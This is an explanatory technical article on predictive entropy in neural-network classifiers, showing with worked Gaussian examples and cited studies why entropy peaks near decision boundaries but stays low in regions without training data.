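# Why predictive entropy misses regions without training data, and where it is high in a trained classifier

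## What predictive entropy measures and how it is used

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or a medical scan, to one of a fixed list of classes. Most classifiers today are neural networks that output a probability for each class. Predictive entropy is a number calculated from those probabilities. It is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally probable. Engineers treat a high value as a reason not to trust the prediction.

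Practitioners compute the entropy of the prediction for each new input and, if it exceeds a threshold, withhold the prediction or pass it to a person. For example, the designers of a monitor that looks for pores and cracks while a machine prints metal parts might ask an operator to review every prediction with higher entropy than a 91% to 9% split between two classes. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, describes systems that flag the most ambiguous cases for a clinician, often the 20% with the highest entropy. Entropy can also guide data collection. *When uncertainty guides learning* uses it to choose which kidney scans a person should label next.

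*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) traces prediction with a "reject option", also called selective prediction, back to work by Chow in 1970. Such a system answers fewer inputs in exchange for higher accuracy on those it answers. *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) defines coverage as the share of inputs for which the system still gives an answer. Suppose a classifier gets 100 of 1,000 inputs wrong, and the 200 inputs with the highest entropy include 80 of those errors. Withholding answers for those 200 leaves 800 answers with 20 errors, so the error rate falls from 10% to 2.5% at 80% coverage. Accuracy improves this way only if errors are concentrated among the high-entropy inputs.

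### From class scores to entropy

The last layer of a classifying network produces one unnormalised score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. For logits z₁ to z_K, where K is the number of classes, the probability of class k is

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Take three classes with logits 4, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The Shannon entropy of these probabilities is

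H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

The three classes contribute 0.21, 0.36 and 0.19 bits, for a total of 0.76 bits. The maximum for three classes is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Many papers use natural logarithms and report entropy in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). The maximum grows with the number of classes, so *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* divides the entropy by log K to get a score between 0 and 1.

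The probabilities depend only on the gaps between the logits. Logits of 14, 12 and 11 give exactly the same probabilities as 4, 2 and 1, because adding a constant to every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor. Doubling the logits to 8, 4 and 2 keeps the classes in the same order but raises the top probability to 0.98 and lowers the entropy to 0.15 bits. If two classes tie, as with logits of 4, 4 and 1, the entropy is 1.14 bits. Entropy is therefore high when the top classes have similar logits, as they do along decision boundaries, the sets of inputs where the two highest logits are equal.

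Softmax entropy is the entropy of a single network's output probabilities. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the probabilities the system finally uses, so for a single network the two are the same. For an ensemble, which averages the outputs of several networks, predictive entropy is the entropy of the average.

Training gives these probabilities their meaning. The standard training loss is cross-entropy, which charges the network −log p for the probability p that it gave to the correct label. Suppose that inputs of a certain kind carry label k in a fraction qₖ of cases. The average loss on them is then

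−Σₖ qₖ log pₖ = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far p is from q. It is never negative and is zero only when p equals q. The predictions of a flexible network with plenty of data therefore move towards the true label frequencies, and their entropy moves towards the entropy of the labels. If two classes are equally common among such inputs, the correct entropy is 1 bit, and further training should not lower it. This argument holds only where there are training examples to average over.

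### Three questions and one score

People use predictive entropy to answer three different questions: whether a prediction is likely to be wrong, whether the classes are ambiguous for this input, so that a careful expert could hesitate too, and whether the training data contained anything like it.

The answers can differ for the same input. A scrawled digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 is ambiguous, yet it may closely resemble hundreds of training images. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (Fakour, Mosleh and Ramezani, 2024) gives an example of the opposite kind, with invented probabilities. A network that distinguishes cats from dogs receives a photograph of a cactus. Softmax probabilities must sum to 1 over the available classes, so the output cannot express "neither". The network returns 0.15 and 0.85, which gives an entropy of 0.61 bits.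 A photograph that shows both a cat and a dog gets 0.5 and 0.5, or 1 bit. If a person checked only inputs with entropy above 0.8 bits, they would review the photograph of the cat and dog, while the cactus would be accepted as one of the two animals.

An empty region is a part of the input space where the training distribution has no or almost no probability. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution than the training data. *Shaping Parameter Contribution Patterns for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, for inputs from a distribution that shares no labels with the classifier's list, like the cactus. OOD inputs often fall in empty regions, but not always. For example, a picture from a new camera has a different origin from the training pictures but may still look just like them.

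### Two kinds of uncertainty

Researchers usually divide uncertainty into two parts. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from overlapping classes or noisy labels, and collecting more data cannot remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and more data would reduce it. Whether an input is ambiguous is a question about aleatoric uncertainty, while whether it is unfamiliar is a question about epistemic uncertainty. Either kind can cause an error.

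The division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends partly on how the modeller describes the data. Fakour and colleagues illustrate this with two classes that overlap when the model has only one measurement per sample. Adding a second measurement separates the classes, so aleatoric uncertainty falls. It also spreads the same samples over a larger space, leaving more gaps, so epistemic uncertainty rises.

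A single softmax entropy cannot separate the two parts. An ensemble offers a way to try, because its members may disagree. If M networks give the probabilities p₁ to p_M and their average is p̄, then

H(p̄) = I + (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ)

Predictive entropy equals mutual information plus the average entropy of the ensemble members. The mutual information I measures how much the members disagree. It is zero when they all give the same probabilities and positive otherwise. Researchers commonly treat I as the epistemic part and the average member entropy as the aleatoric part.

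An example with two networks and two classes illustrates the identity. Suppose one network gives class A a probability of 0.99 and the other gives it 0.01. The average is 0.5, so the predictive entropy is 1 bit. Each network has an entropy of 0.08 bits, which leaves 0.92 bits of mutual information. If both networks instead give class A 0.5, the predictive entropy is still 1 bit, but each network also has an entropy of 1 bit, so the mutual information is 0. A threshold on predictive entropy treats these two cases alike, although more data might settle the disagreement in the first and would not change the shared 0.5 in the second. If both networks give class A 0.99, the predictive entropy is 0.08 bits and the mutual information is 0, whether or not the training data contained anything similar to the input.

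van Lente, Pluim and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing online adaptive radiotherapy with uncertainty based segmentation error and out-of-distribution detection*, gave the two quantities separate jobs. Their network outlines the prostate, bladder and rectum on magnetic resonance scans. In place of an ensemble they used Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units of one network and repeats the prediction, here 50 times. They used predictive entropy, calculated class by class, to find wrongly labelled pixels. At least 97% of correct predictions had values of 0.05 or less, and at least 70% of wrong ones had values above 0.10. (Each value is a single term −p ln p, which cannot exceed 0.37.) To recognise unfamiliar scans they used mutual information averaged over the whole scan, and it separated the patients' scans completely from scans of ten healthy volunteers. The volunteers' scans came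 from a different imaging sequence with visibly different contrast, so this was a fairly easy test with few people in it.

### How entropy became a score for unfamiliar inputs

Most later work on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection builds on *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016). According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), that paper coined the term "out-of-distribution detection". Hendrycks and Gimpel treated detecting errors and detecting OOD inputs as separate tasks but proposed the same score for both, the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability of the top class. They also tried the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's probabilities and a uniform distribution. For K classes, this divergence equals log K − H(p), so it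 ranks inputs in the reverse order of entropy. Its results correlated highly with those of the maximum probability. With only two classes, entropy and maximum probability always give the same uncertainty ranking.

They evaluated the scores with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For OOD detection, this is the probability that a score ranks a random OOD input as more uncertain than a random familiar one. Chance is 50% and perfect separation is 100%. For error detection, the comparison is between a random wrong prediction and a random correct one. For example, in *MultiRetNet*, a 2026 paper on grading diabetic eye disease, the classifier got 70 test cases right, with an average entropy of 0.456, and 15 wrong, with an average of 0.686. That makes 1,050 pairs of one correct and one wrong case. According to the paper's rank test, the correct case had the higher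 entropy in 255 pairs and the wrong case in the other 795, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 76%.

An AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and the classifier gave its top class an average probability of 91%. The AUROC for telling noise from digits was still 90%, because real digits mostly received even higher probabilities. The AUROC also doesn't reflect how rare the inputs of interest are. The same classifier got 1.7% of the real digits wrong. The AUROC for finding these errors was 97%, but the area under the precision–recall curve, which falls as false alarms increase relative to correct detections, was only 48%.

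Hendrycks and Gimpel's language experiments also show that "OOD" can be only loosely related to missing data. They trained a network on *Wall Street Journal* text to label each word's part of speech. The AUROC for recognising words from tweets as OOD was 80%, but for words from weblogs it was 61%. They attribute the lower figure to the weblogs' similarity to the newspaper text.

A second common measure, the false-positive rate at 95% true positives, is the share of OOD inputs that pass as familiar when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced ODIN, a method that widens the gap between the softmax scores of familiar and unfamiliar images, and reported a reduction in this rate from 34.7% to 4.3%. The rate is often easier to use than an AUROC for someone running a system, because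 it gives the share of unfamiliar inputs that would be accepted at a threshold they might actually choose. Some authors count the OOD inputs as the positives instead, so figures from different papers are comparable only if they use the same definition.

In a sample of ten papers from 2016 to 2020, nine scored OOD inputs by the probability of the top class, three by predictive entropy and two by mutual information; some used more than one score. The choice between entropy and top-class probability often makes little difference. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) reports both for networks trained to recognize the ten kinds of object in CIFAR-10 photographs and then tested on images of house numbers. With ordinary cross-entropy training, the AUROC was 88.4% for entropy and 88.2% for top-class probability. The results varied considerably between training runs, and in some runs the network labeled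 house numbers with high confidence.

Entropy is still routinely used as an OOD score. *Compact Circulant Layers with Spectral Priors* (Margaryan and Hamelryck, 2026) used it to test whether small networks trained on handwritten digits could recognise pictures of clothing as unfamiliar. The AUROC ranged from 0.62 to 0.84 depending on the design of the hidden layer. In their study of galaxy images, Prakash, Desai and Srijith (2026) call entropy a useful baseline for OOD detection. But in their cross-entropy model, merging and irregular galaxies, which were absent from training, had only slightly higher entropy on average than the familiar types, and the two distributions overlapped heavily.

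The case for a score that mixes both kinds of uncertainty is stronger when the goal is to detect errors. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) compared total entropy with its epistemic part on a language task where human annotators often disagree. Total entropy detected misclassified texts with an AUROC of 0.698, compared with 0.639 for the epistemic part alone.

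*Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (Sørensen, Richter and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these uses. Its networks, trained on ordinary mice, label four-second windows of rodent brain recordings as wakefulness or one of two sleep stages. For a single U-Sleep network, predictive entropy had an AUROC of 0.76 for finding windows on which two human scorers disagreed, and 0.72 for recognising whole recordings from other laboratories, from mice with a different genotype or from rats. For windows with signal artifacts the AUROC was 0.44, which is below chance and means that the corrupted windows tended to have slightly lower entropy than the clean ones.

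## Where the entropy of a trained classifier is high

With two classes, softmax entropy depends on a single number, the difference d between the two logits. One class gets the probability 1/(1 + exp(−d)) and the other gets the rest. The entropy, in nats, then simplifies to

H(d) = log(1 + exp(−|d|)) + |d| / (1 + exp(|d|))

The entropy peaks at 1 bit when the logit difference d is 0 and the two classes tie. A difference of 1 in either direction gives 0.84 bits, 2 gives 0.53, 4 gives 0.13 and 8 gives 0.004. For large differences the entropy in nats is close to (|d| + 1) exp(−|d|), so it declines roughly exponentially, and from a difference of about 3 onwards each further unit cuts it by more than half. The entropy depends on the input only through d, so two inputs with the same logit difference have the same entropy, even if one resembles thousands of training examples and the other resembles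 none.

### Two overlapping classes

A small example shows where this puts the high entropy. The inputs are points (x₁, x₂) in a plane, and the two classes are equally common. The points of each class form a Gaussian cloud with unit variance in every direction, one around (−2, 0) and the other around (2, 0). Bayes' rule gives the exact log-odds of the right-hand class, which are the difference between the two log densities:

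½[(x₁ + 2)² + x₂²] − ½[(x₁ − 2)² + x₂²] = 4x₁

The terms in x₂ cancel. A classifier with logits 2x₁ and −2x₁ therefore has exactly the right probabilities at every point of the plane, and its decision boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 0. Here are its entropy and the density of the data at six points:

| Point | Location | Logit difference | Entropy (bits) | Data density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | midway between the classes | 0 | 1 | 0.022 |
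| (0.5, 0) | just right of the boundary | 2 | 0.53 | 0.029 |
| (1, 0) | inner side of the right-hand class | 4 | 0.13 | 0.049 |
| (2, 0) | centre of the right-hand class | 8 | 0.004 | 0.080 |
| (10, 0) | far to the right | 40 | practically 0 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| (0, 10) | far up the boundary | 0 | 1 | 4 × 10⁻²⁴ |

The point (10, 0) lies eight standard deviations from the nearest class centre, so a training set of any realistic size would contain no points near it. Its entropy is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ bits, far below the 0.004 bits at the class centre, so a prediction can be more certain where there is no training data than for the most typical member of a class.

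The data density at (0, 10) is about 240 million times lower than at (10, 0), and the entropy there is one bit. An entropy-based monitor would flag this point, but only because the decision boundary happens to extend up into this empty region. The entropy at (0, 0), in the middle of the data, is also one bit.

Lowering the threshold doesn't help. At 0.5 bits, a system would flag about 6% of the points that the two classes produce. At 0.01 bits, it would flag 41% of them and still accept (10, 0). The classifier in the example is exact, so poor training doesn't cause these errors. They occur because its probabilities depend only on the ratio of the two class densities, not on their size.

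Trained networks show a similar pattern. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) mapped the predictive entropy of a small network on synthetic two-dimensional data. Certainty was constant over large areas beyond the training points, except at the decision boundaries. *Detecting OODs as datapoints with High Uncertainty* (Kaur, Jha and colleagues, 2021) trained a classifier on two interlocking half-moons and placed three clusters of unfamiliar points around them. The top softmax probability, which gives the same uncertainty ranking as entropy when there are two classes, detected only the unfamiliar points on or near the decision boundary. A score based on distance from the training data detected a different cluster, far from both moons. Together, the two scores detected only 63% of the unfamiliar points when set to accept 95% of the familiar ones.

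### The width of the band

The last layer of most classifiers is linear. It computes the logit of class k as wₖ·h + bₖ, where h is the vector of features from the last hidden layer, wₖ is a weight vector and bₖ is a constant called the bias. With two classes, the logit difference is

d(h) = (w₁ − w₂)·h + (b₁ − b₂)

The decision boundary d = 0 is a flat surface in feature space, a line if there are two features and a plane if there are three. A feature vector at distance r from the boundary has a logit difference of r times ‖w₁ − w₂‖, the length of the weight difference. If the entropy exceeds some threshold wherever |d| is below a value c, the region of high entropy is a band of width

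2c / ‖w₁ − w₂‖

For a threshold of 0.5 bits, c is 2.09. In the example, the features are the coordinates and the weight difference is (4, 0), which has length 4. The band is therefore 4.18/4, or about 1.05, wide. It runs from x₁ = −0.52 to x₁ = 0.52, extends infinitely in the vertical direction, and contains 6.4% of the data.

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, prove a general version of this for OOD detection. If a detector flags inputs whose uncertainty score is higher than that of, say, 95% of the training data, then for two classes with opposite weight vectors it flags only the region of feature space between two flat surfaces parallel to the decision boundary. This holds for both entropy and top-class probability. In the Gaussian example, this band is 0.85 wide, and the entropy at its edges is 0.62 bits. If unfamiliar inputs were spread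 evenly over the square from −10 to 10 in both coordinates, about 4% would land in the band. A score that used the true data density, and also accepted 95% of familiar points, would flag more than 90% of the square.

The band has constant width in feature space, but in input space it follows the bends of the boundary and is narrower where the logit difference d changes faster with the input. When the band is narrow, its width is approximately 2c divided by the length of the gradient of d at the boundary. A small change to an image can therefore move it across the whole band where the band is narrow, but barely change its entropy where the band is wide.

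### Ties among several classes

With more than two classes, a tie between the top two gives an entropy of 1 bit if all the others have negligible probability. A tie among m classes gives log₂ m bits. The maximum, log₂ K, requires all K classes to tie. In a classifier with 1,000 classes, the maximum is 9.97 bits, so a two-way tie reaches only a tenth of it. A monitor with a threshold at half the maximum would miss every such tie.

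Entropy can also be fairly high when one class is far more probable than any other. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes gives its top class 95% and spreads the remaining 5% evenly over the other 999. The entropy is 0.78 bits, the same as for a 77% to 23% split between two classes. The many small probabilities contribute most of it. To reach 95%, the top class needs a logit 9.9 higher than that of each of the other 999 classes, compared with 2.9 higher if there were only one other class.

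Each pair of classes that share a decision boundary adds its own band of high uncertainty. Pearce and colleagues combine these bands, each with flat, parallel edges, to approximate the region where top-class probability indicates high uncertainty. They prove that the approximation becomes accurate far from the places where boundaries meet. Near those places, a third class also has some of the probability, so the true region is larger and has curved edges.

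A tie among K classes also has to satisfy K − 1 equations at once. In a plane, three classes typically tie only at isolated points, and four do not tie anywhere. A network with many features has more room for such ties. Pearce and colleagues found that the biases of trained networks tend to be small. If the biases are zero, all the classes tie where every feature is zero.

Adding a third class to the Gaussian example also changes the entropy in empty regions. The new class is centred at (0, 3.46), 4 units from each of the other two centres, and all three classes are equally common. They are equally probable at (0, 1.15), where the entropy is 1.58 bits. At (0, 0) the entropy rises slightly, from 1 to 1.07 bits. At (0, 10) it falls from 1 bit to practically 0, because the new class is much closer than the other two and gets nearly all the probability. The boundary between the original two classes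 no longer reaches that point. There are still almost no data there, since the nearest class centre is 6.5 standard deviations away. At (0, −10) the entropy is still 1 bit.

### Overlap and label noise keep the band wide

Training determines the weights that set the width of the band. If the classes overlap, or if some labels are wrong, large weights increase the loss on misclassified examples, where cross-entropy grows roughly in proportion to the logit difference. The weights that minimize the total loss balance this increase against the reduction from more confidence on correctly classified examples.

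Moving the two Gaussian classes closer together increases their overlap and widens the band of high entropy. With centres at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), the exact log-odds become 2x₁. The weight difference is half as long, so the band where entropy exceeds 0.5 bits is twice as wide, about 2.1. The band now contains half the data, up from 6%, because it is wider and the classes have moved into it.

Label noise has a similar effect on a linear classifier, even if the classes stay where they are. If the centres are back at −2 and 2 and random errors flip 10% of the labels, minimising the average cross-entropy over all such data gives a logit difference of about x₁, instead of 4x₁ with clean labels. The band widens from 1.05 to about 4.2 and contains more than half the data.

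With 10% of labels flipped at random, the correct probability of a class never exceeds 90%, so the correct entropy never falls below 0.47 bits. A linear classifier cannot keep its entropy above this minimum everywhere, because its logit difference keeps growing with distance from the boundary. At (10, 0), the classifier fitted to the noisy labels has an entropy of 0.0008 bits. Noisy labels widen the band of high entropy around the boundary, but they do not extend it to the empty space on either side.

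### Continued training on separable data narrows it

The balance disappears if the training data are separable, meaning that some boundary classifies every example correctly. Doubling all the weights that produce such a boundary doubles every logit difference in favor of the correct class, which lowers every example's loss. The loss is 0.127 nats at a logit difference of 2, 0.018 at 4, and 0.0003 at 8. It never reaches zero, so no finite set of weights is optimal.

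Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out how fast the weights grow. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss most steeply. For a linear classifier with two classes, they proved that the weights after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

Here w is the weight vector that gives the logit difference, and ŵ is a fixed vector in the maximum-margin direction, which puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all data sets, so the direction of the weights settles while their length keeps growing. The same holds for several classes with the cross-entropy loss.

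The band therefore narrows as training continues. The vector ŵ gives the nearest training examples a logit difference of 1, so during training their logit difference grows like log t and their entropy shrinks roughly like (log t)/t. If we keep only the leading term, the band above 0.5 bits fills 2.09/log t of the gap between the boundary and those examples, which is 30% after 1,000 steps and 15% after a million. Fewer and fewer inputs fall inside the band, although the boundary may hardly move. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical survey of deep learning, also describes late training as mostly an increase in the length of the weight vector, with a slow rotation towards the maximum-margin direction.

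The logarithm makes this slow. Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on the CIFAR-10 photographs without any penalty on large weights. Between 50 and 4,000 passes through the training data, the norm of the last layer's weights rose from 13.6 to 27.5. If the features had stayed the same and all the weights had grown in proportion, the bands would have become half as wide. Over the same period, the error rate on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but their average loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. Soudry and colleagues attribute the higher loss to the growing weights. An image on the wrong side of the boundary stays misclassified, and its loss increases as the logit difference grows. The network therefore made fewer mistakes, but more of the remaining ones had low entropy.

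The theorem covers only linear classifiers and a few restricted kinds of deep network. According to *Position* (2026), a paper about research practice in machine learning, Lyu and Li extended the result in 2020 to homogeneous deep networks, in which scaling all the weights scales the output by a power of the same factor. They also observed growing margins in networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR images. The direction of the weight vector depends on the training algorithm. In a small test by Soudry and colleagues, the optimiser Adam reached zero training error but did not converge to the maximum-margin boundary, so it would put the band in a different place. The weight vector grows longer under any algorithm that drives the loss of a linear classifier towards zero, because the loss cannot reach zero with finite weights.

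This can happen even when the classes overlap, because a finite training set may still be separable. In the Gaussian example, 2.3% of points lie on the wrong side of x₁ = 0, so a sample of 20 points has a 63% chance of containing none of them. Gradient descent on such a sample would eventually make the weights too large and the band too narrow for the true overlap. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) points out that if there are far more dimensions than training examples, the examples are separable with high probability. The network then has no training errors to limit the growth of its weights, even though it will make errors on new data because the classes overlap.

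Weight decay, a penalty on the squared length of the weights, restores a finite optimum. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) varied its strength in a 110-layer network trained on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100. With less weight decay, the network's confidence matched its accuracy less well, and calibration kept improving as they increased the penalty beyond the point of best accuracy. They suggested that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce the loss further by becoming more confident. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) cites later theoretical results that complicate this account, in which adding parameters to high-dimensional logistic regression does not make calibration steadily worse.

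### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues also popularised a simple correction for overconfidence called temperature scaling. After training, all the logits are divided by one positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax is applied. A temperature above 1 brings the logits closer together and raises the entropy, and a temperature below 1 does the opposite. The network's weights and its predicted class stay the same.

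For two classes, the logit difference becomes d/T, and the width of the band becomes

2cT / ‖w₁ − w₂‖

The band is thus T times as wide. If overtraining doubled the weights in the Gaussian example, the logit difference would be 8x₁ and the band would be only 0.52 wide. A temperature of 2 would restore the exact probabilities everywhere, because the weights already had the right direction and only their size was wrong.

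The usual way to choose T is to minimise the cross-entropy on held-out labelled data. For the network on CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues reported that this reduced the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 16.5% to 1.3%. The held-out data must include some examples that the network misclassifies. Mattei and Loureiro prove that the best temperature is zero if there are none, which would shrink the band to nothing. As on separable data, more confidence always lowers the loss when there are no mistakes to penalise. They suggest keeping T at 1 or above when the held-out set is small.

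Changing the temperature T changes which inputs exceed a fixed entropy threshold, but with two classes it cannot change how inputs rank by entropy. Entropy falls as |d|/T rises, and T is the same for every input, so the input with the smaller |d| has the higher entropy at every temperature. The AUROC for detecting errors or OOD inputs therefore stays the same, as does the set of the most uncertain 5% of inputs. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) notes the same for language models that choose between two options.

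The classifier is therefore more certain at the empty point (10, 0) than at the class centre (2, 0) at every temperature. Applying a temperature of 2 to the exact classifier raises the entropy at the class centre from 0.004 to 0.13 bits, while the entropy at (10, 0) is still below a millionth of a bit. The entropy at (10, 0) reaches 0.5 bits only at a temperature of about 19, when the entropy at the class centre is 0.97 bits. At (0, 10), the entropy is 1 bit at every temperature.

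Mattei and Loureiro give a formula that explains why some points respond more than others. If β = 1/T, then

dH/dβ = −β Var(z)

where Var(z) is the variance of the logits, weighted by the class probabilities at that temperature. With two classes, this variance is p(1 − p)d². It is zero at a tie and almost zero when one class has nearly all the probability. A small change in temperature therefore has most effect on inputs in between, with logit differences of around 2.4, close to the edge of the 0.5-bit band.

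With three or more classes, changing the temperature can change the order of inputs by uncertainty, because entropy then depends on several gaps between logits. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives an example with two inputs, whose logits are (−2, −3, −3) and (0, −0.1, −3). The first input has the higher top-class probability at a temperature of 1, 0.576 against 0.512, but the lower one at a temperature of 3, 0.411 against 0.428. The first input has higher entropy at both temperatures, so whether the order changes also depends on which uncertainty score is used.

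Changing the temperature can also reverse which of two images has the higher entropy. In a four-class example from *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025), one image has probabilities of 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20, and another has 0.38, 0.30, 0.26 and 0.06. Their entropies are 1.92 and 1.80 bits. Lowering the temperature to 0.3 changes them to 1.14 and 1.40 bits, because the first image's probability concentrates on its top class, while three classes in the second keep substantial probability.

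It is less clear how much such changes matter in practice. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* argues that temperature scaling can improve the ranking only for a very small subset of inputs. But *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) measured a substantial drop in ranking quality at an unusually high temperature of about 15. The AUROC of a softmax score for separating correct from wrong predictions fell from 0.841 to 0.789, averaged over ten training runs. Most of the decline came between temperatures of 1 and 10, after which the curve flattened.

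The ranking of inputs by entropy should also become fixed at high temperature T, where entropy is approximately log K − V/(2T²). Here V is the variance of the K logits, with every class weighted equally. The ranking depends only on V, so two inputs with the same overall spread of logits get nearly the same entropy, even if one has a close runner-up and the other has none.

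## Why training does not fix the entropy where there are no data

In the Gaussian example, the exact classifier is almost certain at (10, 0), although practically no data lie there. More data from the same two classes, or longer training, would not raise the entropy at that point, because even a perfect classifier's entropy does not depend on how much data lie near an input. Separately, the training loss hardly constrains the output in empty regions, so an imperfect classifier can have any entropy there.

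### The same label probabilities with different data

The distribution that generates labelled data is a product of two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x)

The data distribution p(x, y) is the product of p(x), the density of inputs at x, and p(y|x), the probability of each label for that input. A perfect classifier outputs p(y|x), so its entropy does not depend on p(x). Two data distributions can therefore put very different amounts of data near x and give the same entropy there.

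Two changes to the Gaussian example raise the density at a point without changing the entropy there. The first stretches both clouds vertically, so that their standard deviation in x₂ is 10 instead of 1. The terms in x₂ still cancel, so the log-odds are still 4x₁ and the perfect classifier is the same at every point. The density at (0, 10) rises from 4 × 10⁻²⁴ to 0.0013, while the entropy there stays at 1 bit. The second change keeps the original clouds but draws half of all inputs from a new cloud around (10, 0), with the same label probabilities at each point as before. The density at (10, 0) rises to 0.080, as high as it originally was at the class centre, but the entropy is still 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ bits. A monitor that uses only the entropy therefore accepts an input at (10, 0) with or without training data nearby.

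Trained networks can behave similarly. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, trained networks on 10%, 20% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 training set and tested them on the same held-out images. The average softmax entropy was 0.32, 0.23 and 0.27, with no clear trend. The mutual information of an ensemble trained on the same subsets fell from 0.46 to 0.22 to 0.05.

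Entropy and density can still be related within a particular data set. In the Gaussian example, the data are sparser midway between the classes than at their centres, so among typical inputs high entropy goes with somewhat lower density. This relation need not hold outside the data, and at (10, 0) it reverses.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that scores based on a classifier's probabilities do not separate uncertainty about the label from uncertainty about whether the input is unfamiliar. They conclude that no small change to the scoring rule can make a classifier trained only on familiar classes recognise unfamiliar inputs reliably.

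Mukhoti and colleagues point out that the entropy is undefined where p(x) is exactly zero, because the label probability, p(x, y)/p(x), becomes 0/0. A network still outputs probabilities for such an input, but there are no true label frequencies for them to approach.

### The training loss has no term for empty regions

For a classifier that gives class k the probability fₖ(x), where the true probability is p(k|x), the expected cross-entropy loss is

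L(f) = ∫ p(x) [−Σₖ p(k|x) log fₖ(x)] dx

The bracket is the average loss at one input, and p(x) is the weight of that input. Where p(x) is zero, the classifier's output does not affect the total loss. Two classifiers that agree wherever there are data therefore have the same loss, even if one is certain everywhere else and the other gives all classes equal probability there.

In the Gaussian example, p(x) is never exactly zero, but it can be negligible. If we change the exact classifier's output to 50–50 wherever x₁ is above 8, the entropy there rises from practically 0 to 1 bit. Only a fraction 4.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ of inputs fall in that region, and the loss on each rises by 0.69 nats, so the expected loss rises by 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats. Training uses the average loss over a finite training set, and only about one in 2,000 training sets of a million points would contain any point from that region. On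 all the others, the two classifiers have exactly the same loss.

The output in an empty region then depends on the network and the training procedure. Take a network with a single number x as its input and training data that all lie below −2 or above 2. Its hidden units are ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Three extra units can add this term to the logit difference:

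a [ReLU(x + 2) − 2 ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 2)]

The term is a triangular bump with height 2a at x = 0. It is zero wherever there are training data, so the loss is the same for every value of a. If the logit difference at x = 0 is 0 without the bump, the entropy there is 1 bit. Adding the bump with a = 5 raises the logit difference to 10 and lowers the entropy to 0.0007 bits.

The architecture determines whether such a bump is possible. A linear classifier cannot produce one, because its logit difference is a straight line across the gap. If the bump is possible, its size can depend on the initial weights. The derivative of the loss with respect to a is zero, so gradient descent on a alone would leave a at its starting value. Weight decay would shrink a towards zero because large weights add to the penalty, not because data at x = 0 support an entropy of 1 bit.

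Training changes the output in regions without data, because the same weights produce the output everywhere. For example, when a linear classifier is trained on separable data, its weights grow. This also lowers the entropy at distant points such as (10, 0), even though there are no training examples nearby to justify greater certainty.

Training on labels alone also does little to make a model represent where the data lie. Mukhoti and colleagues demonstrated this on synthetic two-dimensional data with 4% label noise. Their model consisted of three Gaussian clouds, one per class, and provided both label probabilities and a data density. Fitting it to minimise the label loss alone gave a label loss of 0.179 and a density loss of 5.30. Fitting the labels and positions together described the positions better, lowering the density loss to 4.76, but raised the label loss to 0.217. Part of the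 difference may arise because the clouds had to share one shape in the first fit but not in the second.

Correct label probabilities in empty regions would not solve the problem either, since the exact Gaussian classifier has them and its entropy can still be low there. Training needs an additional term that rewards high entropy in these regions. Outlier exposure, which Li and colleagues examine, adds such a term by training the network to assign equal probability to every class on a separate set of unfamiliar inputs.

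### Five networks and one gap

Mukhoti and colleagues tested what happens in a gap in the training data. They trained five networks on the same one-dimensional data, with labels 0 and 1 and no inputs between −2 and 2. Both labels occur between −4.5 and −3.5 and between 3.5 and 4.5, so inputs in these two zones are ambiguous.

In the ambiguous zones, all five networks had high softmax entropy. In the gap, their predictions diverged, and an individual network's entropy could be anywhere from low to high. The predictive entropy of their ensemble was high in both the gap and the ambiguous zones, but its mutual information was high only in the gap.

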